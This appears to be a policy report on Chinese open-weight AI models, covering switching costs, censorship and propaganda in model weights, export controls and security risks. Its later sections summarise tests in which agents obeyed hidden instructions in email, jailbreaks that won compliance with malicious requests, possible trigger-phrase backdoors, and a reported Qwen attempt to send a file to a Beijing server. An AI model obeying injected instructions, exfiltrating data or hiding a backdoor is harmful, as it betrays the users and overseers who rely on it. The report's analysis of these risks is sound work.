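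Alibaba's leverage from withholding new Qwen models also depends on its rivals, because users could move to Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek. Beijing could remove those alternatives by stopping every Chinese lab from publishing. Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss would still be available, though they are smaller than the largest Chinese models. Foreign companies would also have more reason to publish new open models.

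### Skills and software built around one family

An organisation that has adapted a model can't transfer its changes to a model from another family. Further training alters a model's numerical weights, and Gemma's weights are arranged differently from Qwen's. The developer in Nairobi would have to repeat the training on Gemma, but she could reuse her farming questions and answers, which were the expensive part.

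Users who switch models can keep the surrounding software more easily. Both Qwen and Moonshot explain how to run their models with vLLM and SGLang, free programs that also serve models from many other labs. These programs accept requests in a format that OpenAI introduced, so an engineer can often switch an application from Qwen to another model by changing the server address and model name. Qwen ran many of its tests of Qwen3.8-Max inside Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic built for Claude.

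A team that has built a service on a Chinese model would need time to adapt to another one. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max, for example, always reasons at length before it answers, and users can't turn this off, so a team may have designed its service around the delay. Engineers also learn which instructions a model tends to misinterpret, and they would have to relearn this for its replacement. The need to adapt gives Beijing nothing to threaten users with, and a team would face a similar task if it moved from Claude to GPT.

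### Chinese chips and clouds

China would have more leverage over a user who also bought Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend chips need Huawei's software, spare parts and engineers, and a buyer could not replace the chips by downloading an alternative, as it could with a model.

Huawei has shown that its Ascend chips can serve a large Chinese model. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow ran DeepSeek's R1 on a system with room for 384 of the chips, and that each chip generating answers produced about 1,900 tokens a second. Huawei was testing its own product, though, and R1 is less than half the size of DeepSeek V4. Other labs have since adapted their models to Chinese hardware. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) describes Z.ai's 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 as compatible with Huawei chips, and TechNode reports that MiniMax's M4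 supports domestic chips.

These results matter most inside China. A foreign buyer who can get Nvidia's stronger chips has little reason to choose Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese companies are also competing for Huawei's limited supply, so other countries would have trouble buying enough Ascend chips to become dependent on them.

There is no well-documented case of a foreign government adopting the whole package of Chinese models, chips and cloud services. Malaysia came closest, with its quickly disowned plan to run DeepSeek on Huawei chips.

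*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) raises the suspicion that countries which adopt the models will have to follow hardware requirements "dictated by China". American companies host K3 in their own data centres, which is evidence against this. Such requirements would arise only if labs began designing models to run well on Ascend chips and badly on anything else, and the labs would then lose most of their foreign users.

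Chinese cloud services are a more practical concern because customers can already rent them. If Alibaba closed a ministry's account, the ministry could run its copy of Qwen on another company's machines, but its databases, stored documents and security settings would take longer to move. The difficulty of moving them would keep the ministry on Alibaba's cloud, even if it had opened the account to use Qwen.

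### Technical standards

In a June 2026 article quoted by Cheung and Wang, the Chongqing law professor Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that countries that use China's open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone.

The most widely used standard in these downloads is American. The first step in Qwen's instructions for connecting an application to its model is installing OpenAI's software library. Alibaba and Moonshot copied the format developers already used to make switching to their models easy, but this makes it just as easy to switch away.

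Zhang could still prove right about safety tests, labels for AI-written text or rules on training data. A small country without its own experts might adopt the tests that came with its main model. But using the model wouldn't require that, and the country's parliament could adopt European rules while its ministries kept using Qwen. China would have a better chance of setting these standards through votes in WAICO, where it would need other countries to agree.

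### What a ministry would lose if the releases stopped

Suppose a health ministry uses a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to answer questions from clinic staff. It has trained the model on 10,000 examples and runs it on its own servers. Then Alibaba announces that it will publish no more weights.

If Alibaba cut off a ministry that had already downloaded one of its models, the ministry would lose nothing in the first week. The model would give the same answers as before, and the ministry would still receive updates to vLLM, the software it uses to serve the model, because Alibaba doesn't control vLLM. A cautious engineer would make a spare copy of the weights.

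Two years later the model is out of date. Its training data doesn't cover new drugs, although the ministry can supply current guidelines with each question. The bigger disadvantage is that newer models do the same work for less money. On Alibaba's internal test of office tasks, Stan reports, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. If costs fell that much every year, someone two years behind would pay about seven times as much per task as someone with the latest version. That is probably an upper estimate for the ministry, because its questions are simpler than the tasks in the test.

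The ministry could avoid most of this loss by switching to another family. The following figures are invented but plausible:

- Eight rented chips could retrain the new model in two days. At $2 an hour each, that would cost $768.
- Clinicians would need to mark perhaps 2,000 answers from each of two candidate models. At five minutes an answer and $15 an hour, this would take about 333 hours and cost $5,000.
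- Two engineers might spend three months rewriting instructions, repairing connections and running the old and new services side by side. At $4,000 a month each, they would cost $24,000.

The total is about $30,000, almost all of it for labor. The ministry could do the work at any time in those two years while the old service kept running. The cost would be much higher if the ministry had lost its training examples, or if contractors had built 40 different services without recording which model each used. The new service would also be somewhat worse if no other open model handled the ministry's language as well as Qwen did.

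The ministry's position would be different if it had chosen another way to use Qwen.

| How the ministry uses Qwen | If Alibaba stops publishing weights | If Beijing also orders Alibaba to cut the ministry off |
|---|---|---|
| On its own servers | The model slowly goes out of date | No further effect |
| Through an American host | The same, and the host may eventually drop the old model | Little effect, unless the host depends on an agreement with Alibaba |
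| On servers rented from Alibaba | The model slowly goes out of date | The service stops until the ministry moves its copy |
| Through Alibaba's API | No immediate loss, and perhaps access to newer closed models | The service stops at once |

If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, its API customers would at first be better off than everyone else because they would still get its newer models. Some people who now run the weights themselves would probably switch to the API, and their access could then be cut off. This is the most plausible way for Beijing to gain leverage over them, but it only works if Alibaba's closed models are clearly better than the open alternatives.

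### Closed American models and the export programme

A foreign ministry that uses a closed American model depends on Washington in much the same way. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models, then reversed the order, according to a Politico report that Zweifel-Keegan cites. Users of those models had no copy of their own, so a ministry that relied on the latest Claude would have needed a replacement immediately. The ministry with Qwen on its own servers would have had two years to plan one.

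The reversal limited the damage, but customers now know that Washington is willing to use this power. Beijing could give DeepSeek the same order about its API, but no order would be effective against copies of V4-Pro that foreigners had already downloaded.

A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model is protected from a cut-off, whichever country the model comes from. It can keep using Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma without the company's permission.

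The American AI Exports Program offers foreign buyers something closer to the combined package that Chinese companies have struggled to sell. The US Department of Commerce uses financing, advocacy and help with export licences to promote foreign sales of American AI packages that include chips, cloud services and models. By July, 78 sellers had applied to take part, but that figure does not measure purchases by foreign governments. Unnamed executives told Politico that many of the biggest AI companies doubted the programme would do much for their sales. They also worried that the Anthropic order had damaged the sales pitch.

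A government that bought the full American package, including a closed model, would give Washington more leverage than Beijing gets from a downloaded Qwen. It might accept this to get better models and chips, or because it trusts Washington more.

### The comparison with Huawei's network equipment

The two House committees' comparison of Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE equipment is a useful warning that buyers rarely include the cost of switching away when they compare prices, but it is less useful for understanding what a supplier can do after the sale.

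A ministry that downloads a Chinese model depends less on its supplier than a carrier that buys Huawei equipment does. The model's weights don't wear out, and the ministry's next model doesn't have to be compatible with them. A phone network needs its supplier's parts and engineers for as long as it runs. Switching suppliers can also be expensive, because many first-generation 5G networks relied on the carrier's existing 4G equipment and worked best if both came from the same maker. A carrier that wanted to replace Huawei's 5G radios might therefore have to replace its Huawei 4G radios too.

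Qwen is also easier to replace than Huawei's radios. Engineers had to climb towers across rural America to take down the radios, but the health ministry could replace Qwen from its office. The House Committee on Homeland Security is right that finding every copy may be harder. That is a serious problem for a government that wants to remove Chinese models, but it doesn't give Beijing leverage over their users, because Alibaba doesn't know where the copies are either.

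The Huawei comparison fits much better where a ministry rents a Chinese cloud or API, which it needs every day.

Huawei's experience with Android is a closer parallel to open weights. Google publishes Android's basic code, and Huawei built its phones on it. In 2019 Washington restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, and Google had to stop supplying its app store, maps and email for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the free code, but its phone sales outside China collapsed because customers wanted Google's closed services. Foreign users of Qwen don't yet depend on any Chinese service in that way, since they mostly download the model from an American website and run it with free software that Alibaba doesn't control.

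## Do the models carry Beijing's political line or hidden weaknesses abroad?

A Chinese lab has no access to a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately, but it has already shaped how the model answers. Many Chinese models avoid political questions about China or slant their answers. Some of this behaviour is in the weights, so it remains wherever the model is run. In English, the effect is usually smaller than in Chinese and varies a lot between labs. There is no good evidence yet that this behaviour has changed foreigners' opinions. Chinese models have also tended to be less secure than the leading American ones, but there is no solid public evidence that a lab planted a weakness on purpose.

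### What Chinese rules require

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch.

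*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, leaves most of the censorship to companies and then checks up on them. It has audited how models respond to politically sensitive questions. The regulator reported that companies such as 360 got better at blocking such content during a campaign against the abuse of AI from April to July 2025. CNAS adds that technical standards turn broad principles into mandatory tests.

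Article 17 covers services for the public, so a lab could in theory release uncensored weights to foreigners and keep a censored model for its Chinese chatbot. But the lab would have to train and test two models, and people in China could download the uncensored one too.

### In the weights or on the website

A lab can control a model's political answers during training by choosing the text the model learns from and by rewarding approved answers in the last stage. Both methods change the weights, so they affect every copy of the model. The lab can also add a separate filter to its own website or API that blocks certain questions or deletes an answer while the user is reading it. Downloaded copies do not include this filter because it runs on the lab's servers.

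If the developer in Nairobi asked her copy of Qwen about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, her question wouldn't pass through Alibaba's filter, but she might still get a slanted answer. *R1dacted* (2025) used a large set of questions that DeepSeek's R1 avoided and other models answered, and documented censorship in R1 even when people ran it on their own machines. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested nine small open-weight models by running them from their weights. One of them, Qwen3-8B, censored its answers to 74% of a set of pointed questions about Chinese politics.

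Filters can also block work unrelated to politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight Chinese models on questions about companies' annual reports. Only 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08%) ended in a lasting refusal, usually because the report mentioned a Chinese political leader. Whether a question failed depended on both the model and the route used to access it. Through its native route, Kimi K2.6 refused six questions about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive.

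Tests of a lab's own chatbot are weak evidence of how its downloaded model behaves. *Controlling information in the age of AI* found real-time censorship in three Chinese chatbots tested in simplified Chinese, but a company that runs its own copy of Qwen would avoid any censorship that came from the chatbot's filters.

### How often the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while none of the American models refused more than 3%. When DeepSeek did answer, it was completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

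The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just worse overall. ChatGLM, which came out before the Interim Measures took effect, refused only 10% of the time. That low rate fits the theory that regulation causes the refusals, but Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, so their results are better evidence of what the rules can do than of how the models people download now behave.

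Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked newer models for help with peaceful, lawful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government between versions of each request. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request when it named Chinese cities.

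The four American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. The Chinese models also refused requests for help organising people much more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. Earlier research similarly found that censorship of Chinese social media was harsher on collective action than on criticism.

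The 86.1% figure doesn't apply directly to downloaded models. One of the four models, ByteDance's Doubao, is closed, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's filter as refusals. The requests were also unusual, so most foreigners would never run into this limit, although a Chinese student in Toronto who wants help with a petition in Shanghai would.

### Slanted answers

Counting refusals misses fluent but misleading answers. Frank had an AI judge score answers to 16 Chinese-language questions from 1, for neutral, to 5, for pure propaganda. The refusal rate of Alibaba's small models went from 6% for Qwen2.5 in 2024 to 25% for Qwen3, then fell to zero for Qwen3.5 in 2026. Over the same period, their average propaganda score rose from 4.33 to 5, the maximum.

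These scores come from one AI judge and few questions, but human reviewers also found large differences between labs. They classed 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's Chinese answers as propaganda, but none from Z.ai's GLM-4-9B, which was accurate 88% of the time. CNAS's claim that ideological alignment is "deepening with every new model" fits Alibaba's small models, but two other results suggest it does not hold generally.

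One is GLM-4-9B's record, and the other is a wider screen in which Frank compared 32 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects with matching Western ones, pairing Tiananmen, for example, with the Kent State shootings of 1970. Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 treated the two sets about equally, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 and a MiniMax model. Qwen3-8B and Baidu's Ernie censored the Chinese subjects more than the Western ones, by 74 percentage points. Kimi K2's gap was 88 points in an earlier test with only eight questions but 9 points with 32, so small tests of this kind deserve little trust.

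The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that, in its tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The department had a stake in the results, which the commerce secretary used to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but academics without that stake have found similar differences. CAISI's July 2026 assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not cover political answers.

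The slant can also appear in answers about other countries. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports in *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* that Kimi switched to party messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four, whichever country the question was about. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes Estonian tests in which DeepSeek was vague about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and volunteered that China had "consistently supported peace and dialogue". This may matter more abroad than silence on Tiananmen, because people in a country like Estonia are more likely to ask about Ukraine.

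### Chinese, English and other languages

Most of the tests find more censorship in Chinese than in English. Each row below measures something different, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

| Test | What it measures | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking | Party talking points the model agrees with | 7% | 26% |
| CEIAS, Chinese models | Answers with significant party framing, on the ten most affected topics | 24% | 59% |
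| Liu and colleagues, four Chinese models | Political answers that dodge the request without refusing | 2% | 23% |
| Frank, Z.ai's GLM-Z1 | Refusals | 0% | 19% |

GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers about Tiananmen in English but refused to discuss it in Chinese, evidently because of its training and not because it lacked the information.

CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking in Spanish and Arabic and found minimal censorship. That is encouraging for users in Latin America and the Middle East, but the result covers one model from 2025, and none of these studies reports results in Swahili, Hausa or Indonesian. People who use the models in Chinese outside China, including many in Singapore and Malaysia, are the most exposed to censorship.

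Chinese labs aren't responsible for all of the difference between models' answers in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in the Fortune article *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese. Chinese state media is part of the text that models everywhere learn from. Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed much less between languages for the same model than between American and Chinese models.

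American models also show political bias. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found that the judgements varied by the model's region of origin, by language, and among American models. The Chinese models differ in that Beijing requires some of their bias.

### What survives further training

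Perplexity, an American AI search company, made the best-known attempt to remove the censorship from DeepSeek's R1. In early 2025 it retrained the model to answer the questions it had avoided, and called the result R1-1776. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested a version with 70 billion parameters and found that it resisted censorship at full precision, but that a compressed copy again refused in line with the party's position. The retraining may have suppressed the old behaviour without removing it. Many people run compressed copies to save memory, so testing only the full-precision model isn't enough.

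Later work also suggests that the censorship is hard to remove completely. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that censored Chinese models still held much of the knowledge they suppressed. Training them to be honest helped, but no method removed every false answer. When Frank suppressed the internal signal that marks a subject as politically sensitive, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but confused Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Three other models did not have this problem. *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's "information guidance".

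A test by CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, seems to contradict this. CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. DeepSeek's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answer was that the evidence showed they existed. Albergotti (2026) concludes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that Chinese models may be less of a security risk than some people believe.

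The headline is broader than the experiment. The company's own post, cgorlla's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, reports that CTGT trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rather than a Chinese model, on finance. The result kept answering political questions like its American base. If models generally keep the politics of their base through narrow training, a bank that trains Qwen on finance should expect Qwen's politics to remain. The developer in Nairobi should expect the same after training her model on maize and cassava.

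Censorship can also pass into an American base model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found signs of it in the version of R1 that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. Cyberey and Evans (2025) found that models distilled from R1 sometimes suppressed their written reasoning. The training material most likely explains why CTGT's result was different, since CTGT used finance tasks and DeepSeek probably used a much wider range of questions. To test this fairly, researchers could train one copy of the same base model on each kind of material, then ask both copies the same political questions.

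### The claim that downloads are an influence operation

Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson write in The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) that "China is about to run the largest influence operation in history." They add that China won't have to run the operation itself because the world will download it. Goldstein, a former Pentagon technology official, and Benson, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, spent months with their team studying internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with state ties that built an AI system for shaping opinion abroad.

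The GoLaxy documents are evidence that a company close to the Chinese state wanted to use AI to influence foreigners, but not that Alibaba or Moonshot publishes weights for that purpose. GoLaxy's system creates false personas, which someone has to direct at an audience. A Qwen model, by contrast, answers whoever uses it, and Alibaba can't choose those users or change the model's answers once someone has downloaded it.

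A simpler explanation is that Beijing wrote the censorship rules to control what people in China read, and foreigners get the results because labs publish the same models abroad. This exports censorship and may well serve Beijing's interests, but calling it an operation would require evidence that officials or labs shaped the answers with foreign readers in mind. The weak effect in English, Spanish and Arabic suggests they did not, since a campaign aimed at foreigners would presumably work best in the languages they speak.

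The claim is stronger as a warning about the models' effects. People who know little about a subject are the most likely to accept a wrong answer, and Pan and Xu note that a model's apology or plausible falsehood is harder to recognise as censorship than a blocked website. A company that builds a product on a Chinese model can also unknowingly pass on the slant to customers who don't know the product uses that model.

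How many people see slanted answers depends on how the model is used. Suppose 20 of the 20,000 questions the Nairobi developer's farmers ask each day are about politically sensitive subjects. If party framing appeared in 24% of the answers to those questions, the rate CEIAS found in English on its most affected topics, about five farmers a day would see it. A publisher that used the same model to draft a history textbook could put one slanted paragraph in front of 100,000 pupils.

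People who see a slanted answer may not believe it. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* reviews research finding that text written by AI can shift political attitudes about as much as text written by people, but that research doesn't cover Chinese models or the accidental slant in their everyday answers. None of the studies of Chinese models described here measured users' opinions before and after use, so the idea that these models will become the largest influence operation in history is still a prediction. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to use Qwen or an American model for several months, then asking both groups about Taiwan, Xinjiang and Ukraine.

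### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American AI models. The agencies say these Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from the models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies call this copying "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The advisory does not deal with sabotage in Chinese models.

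If the agencies are right, American companies have lost valuable work, and officials in Beijing probably knew. But that does not mean the officials directed it, and Moonshot's use of Claude's answers to train Kimi does not make the model less safe for companies that use it.

### Ordinary flaws and weak safeguards

An ordinary flaw is a mistake that makes a model unsafe for the person using it. For example, an AI agent that reads someone's email may obey an instruction a criminal has hidden in a message. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. CNAS repeated the figure in June 2026 as a fact about "DeepSeek-based agents", although DeepSeek had released newer models by then.

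CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a much better result a month later. None of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, and the model resisted new ones longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American models. So the weakness isn't inherent to Chinese AI. A rushed lab with few security staff could produce it without any instruction from Beijing, and criminals can exploit it as well as Chinese intelligence.

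Weak safeguards mostly endanger people other than the user, because they let the user get help with something harmful. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure 2025 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) says that one DeepSeek model agreed to every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious requests about hacking but none of the ten technical tasks that involved developing an attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

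Better safeguards would help less in an open model than in a closed one, because anyone with the weights can remove them. This applies to both OpenAI's gpt-oss and Kimi. Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model after the summer's break-in because American commercial models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Xinhua had credited that choice to OpenAI.

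### Deliberate sabotage

Officials in Washington also fear that a lab could hide a backdoor in a model, such as a tendency to leak data in certain circumstances. Albergotti writes that nobody has ever backed this fear with solid evidence.

The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring. A model could behave normally in thousands of tests but differently when a prompt contains a rare phrase, and nobody can rule this out by inspecting the model's billions of weights. The Chinese state also has a legal means of requesting such behavior, since the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist intelligence work, as CNAS points out.

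The closest thing to a public example of sabotage is Cohere's report in October that a Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. The report deserves an independent investigation, with the full record of the test. But Cohere sells competing models, and a model trained on large amounts of Chinese software might have picked up the address from an innocent program. A single attempt in one company's test isn't enough to tell whether the model was sabotaged.

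A backdoor in published weights would also be risky for Beijing. Any security agency in the world could keep a copy of the evidence, and a discovery could ruin the lab's business abroad. Chinese local governments run DeepSeek's models too, so they would have the same backdoor unless the lab gave them a separate version.

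## Will Beijing keep letting its strongest models be downloaded?

Beijing was still letting Chinese labs publish their strongest models in early December 2026. In October, two ministries proposed export controls that would cover the most powerful models. The current draft would permit open-weight releases almost automatically, but officials could later use the controls to block one. Labs may also stop releasing their best models' weights before the government requires it, as Alibaba did with its flagship in November.

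Publishing a model's weights spreads Chinese technology further than any API could, but nobody can take the weights back. Officials must therefore judge a model before many people have used it, when they know least about what it can do. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that officials may misjudge some models without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities.

### The Commerce Ministry's meetings

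On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks began in June and also involved the state planning agency, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The talks covered the companies' unreleased models, and the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to a ban on publishing the strongest models.

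The risk analysis company RANE (2026) says Reuters also reported that officials might require export licences for both open and closed models, restrict funding for AI startups, and treat the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under the 2015 National Security Law. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* adds that officials asked companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs.

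Washington had issued its short-lived order against foreign access to Anthropic's latest models on 12 June. That may have given Chinese officials the idea, or both governments may have been reacting to the same advances in AI hacking.

### Three levels of control

Chinese scholars had already worked out a compromise between openness and security. In May 2026 Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a three-level version at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Cheung and Wang call the approach "tiered governance" and describe the levels without naming models or giving numerical limits, so the examples below are guesses.

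| Level | What Chen proposed | Models that might belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose technology | The developer files a record with regulators | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
| Strategic and frontier technology | A security assessment and export controls | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max |
| Core technology bearing on national security | No publication in principle, or a limited opening under strict control | A model trained on military secrets, or a future model that excels at hacking |

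This scheme would hardly affect the developer in Nairobi, since her 8-billion-parameter Qwen would fall in the first level. The hard cases are strong general models on the border between the second and third levels.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would draw that border strictly, with a "negative list" that bars the publication of any model whose weights could help someone synthesise parts of a chemical or biological weapon, or find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, the second test would rule out most good coding models, because finding flaws is part of a programmer's job. It would have ruled out Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which RANE describes as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities.

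In late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning behind tiered governance to a general audience. In August, Cheung and Wang could still describe the idea as a discussion among legal scholars and in party media. Two months later, parts of it appeared in an official draft.

### The October draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The catalogue can be a useful diplomatic tool. In 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to it and so gained a say in any sale. A July 2025 revision added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, according to the notes to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]*.

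On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The large amount of commentary on the proposal can obscure which parts had legal force.

| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| In force from 16 October | Companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies |
| Official proposal, open for comment until 15 November | The bans, licences and exemptions in the draft catalogue |
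| Reported discussion | The options from the July meetings, including National Security Law offences |
| Scholars' proposals | Chen's three levels and Huang's negative list |
| Press commentary | Yuyuan Tantian's explanations of what Beijing wants |

Under the ministries' announcement, the registration rule applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it to foreign users or comes under foreign control. The company must report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price.

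The draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law. It would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and of high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government affairs. Exporters would need licences for models trained on less sensitive "important data", AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities and the most powerful large models.

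Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) carries the Commerce Ministry's full explanation, which covers exemptions at much greater length than bans. Foreigners could use restricted models through an API, a website or an app without an export licence. Technology that companies have already published would be exempt. A lab that wanted to publish the weights of a restricted model would get an automatic licence, a process the ministry describes as 即报即出, roughly "report it and it goes".

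The draft rules make more sense as an attempt to stop private transfers of valuable technology without harming open source than as an attempt mainly to keep dangerous models away from foreigners. A Chinese lab that installed a restricted model on one Brazilian bank's servers would need a licence, which the ministry could refuse. If the lab published the same model for anyone to download, including the bank, it would get the licence automatically.

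Companies may have helped to soften the draft. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI entries had changed since the first draft and reflected many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian is a state outlet and has a reason to present the process as considerate, but a comparison with July supports the lawyers' account. Barring public release was an option then, and an automatic licence has since replaced it. The ministry would also give automatic licences to Chinese firms that have their chips made abroad, although Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft covers some advanced chip designs.

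The ministry calls its approach "graded and classified" (分级分类), which is very close to the scholars' term. But the approach is milder than Chen's proposal, under which frontier models would have had to pass a security assessment before release. The ministry also plans to drop technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, so the controls would move with the frontier.

A general model such as Kimi wasn't built to write malicious code, but it can if someone removes its safeguards. The ministry's explanation doesn't make clear whether such a model counts as banned "malicious code generation" technology. If officials decided that it did, they could stop a release without changing the catalogue.

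### Which models would need a licence?

Yuyuan Tantian gives three examples of the draft's numerical limits: training with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and ability that ranks in the world's top ten. It does not say whether a model must cross one of these limits or all of them. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions only the parameter limit in its summary.

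Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters each, would count on size alone. So would Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which the Japanese business site Timewell puts at about 2.4 trillion. DeepSeek V4, with 1.6 trillion, would not.

The limit on training gives a very different result. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text:

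training operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Large Chinese models usually use only a small share of their parameters for each token. To take invented but plausible figures, training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text would require 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²), or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute limit, even if the model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. The rule may therefore cover almost none of today's Chinese open models if a model has to exceed every limit, but it covers every new Kimi flagship if exceeding one is enough.

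The registration rule has not stopped releases so far. By 23 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, published technology openly and licensed it abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported the news in English two days later.

Kimi's release dates give a rough measure of the delay. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model in July, before the rule existed. K3.1 Pro came out a week after the rule took effect, and its weights followed within about 12 days. If Moonshot had to register K3.1 Pro, doing so delayed the weights very little.

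### Why hacking skills worry both governments

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, and limited access to selected American organisations. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego. Witzke said that as open models become nearly as risky as Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and decide they are too dangerous to release.

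The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. If that is right, an open model as capable as Mythos would appear between August and November. The October draft falls within that period. The ministries may not have made this calculation, but they would have had good reason to act before such a model appeared.

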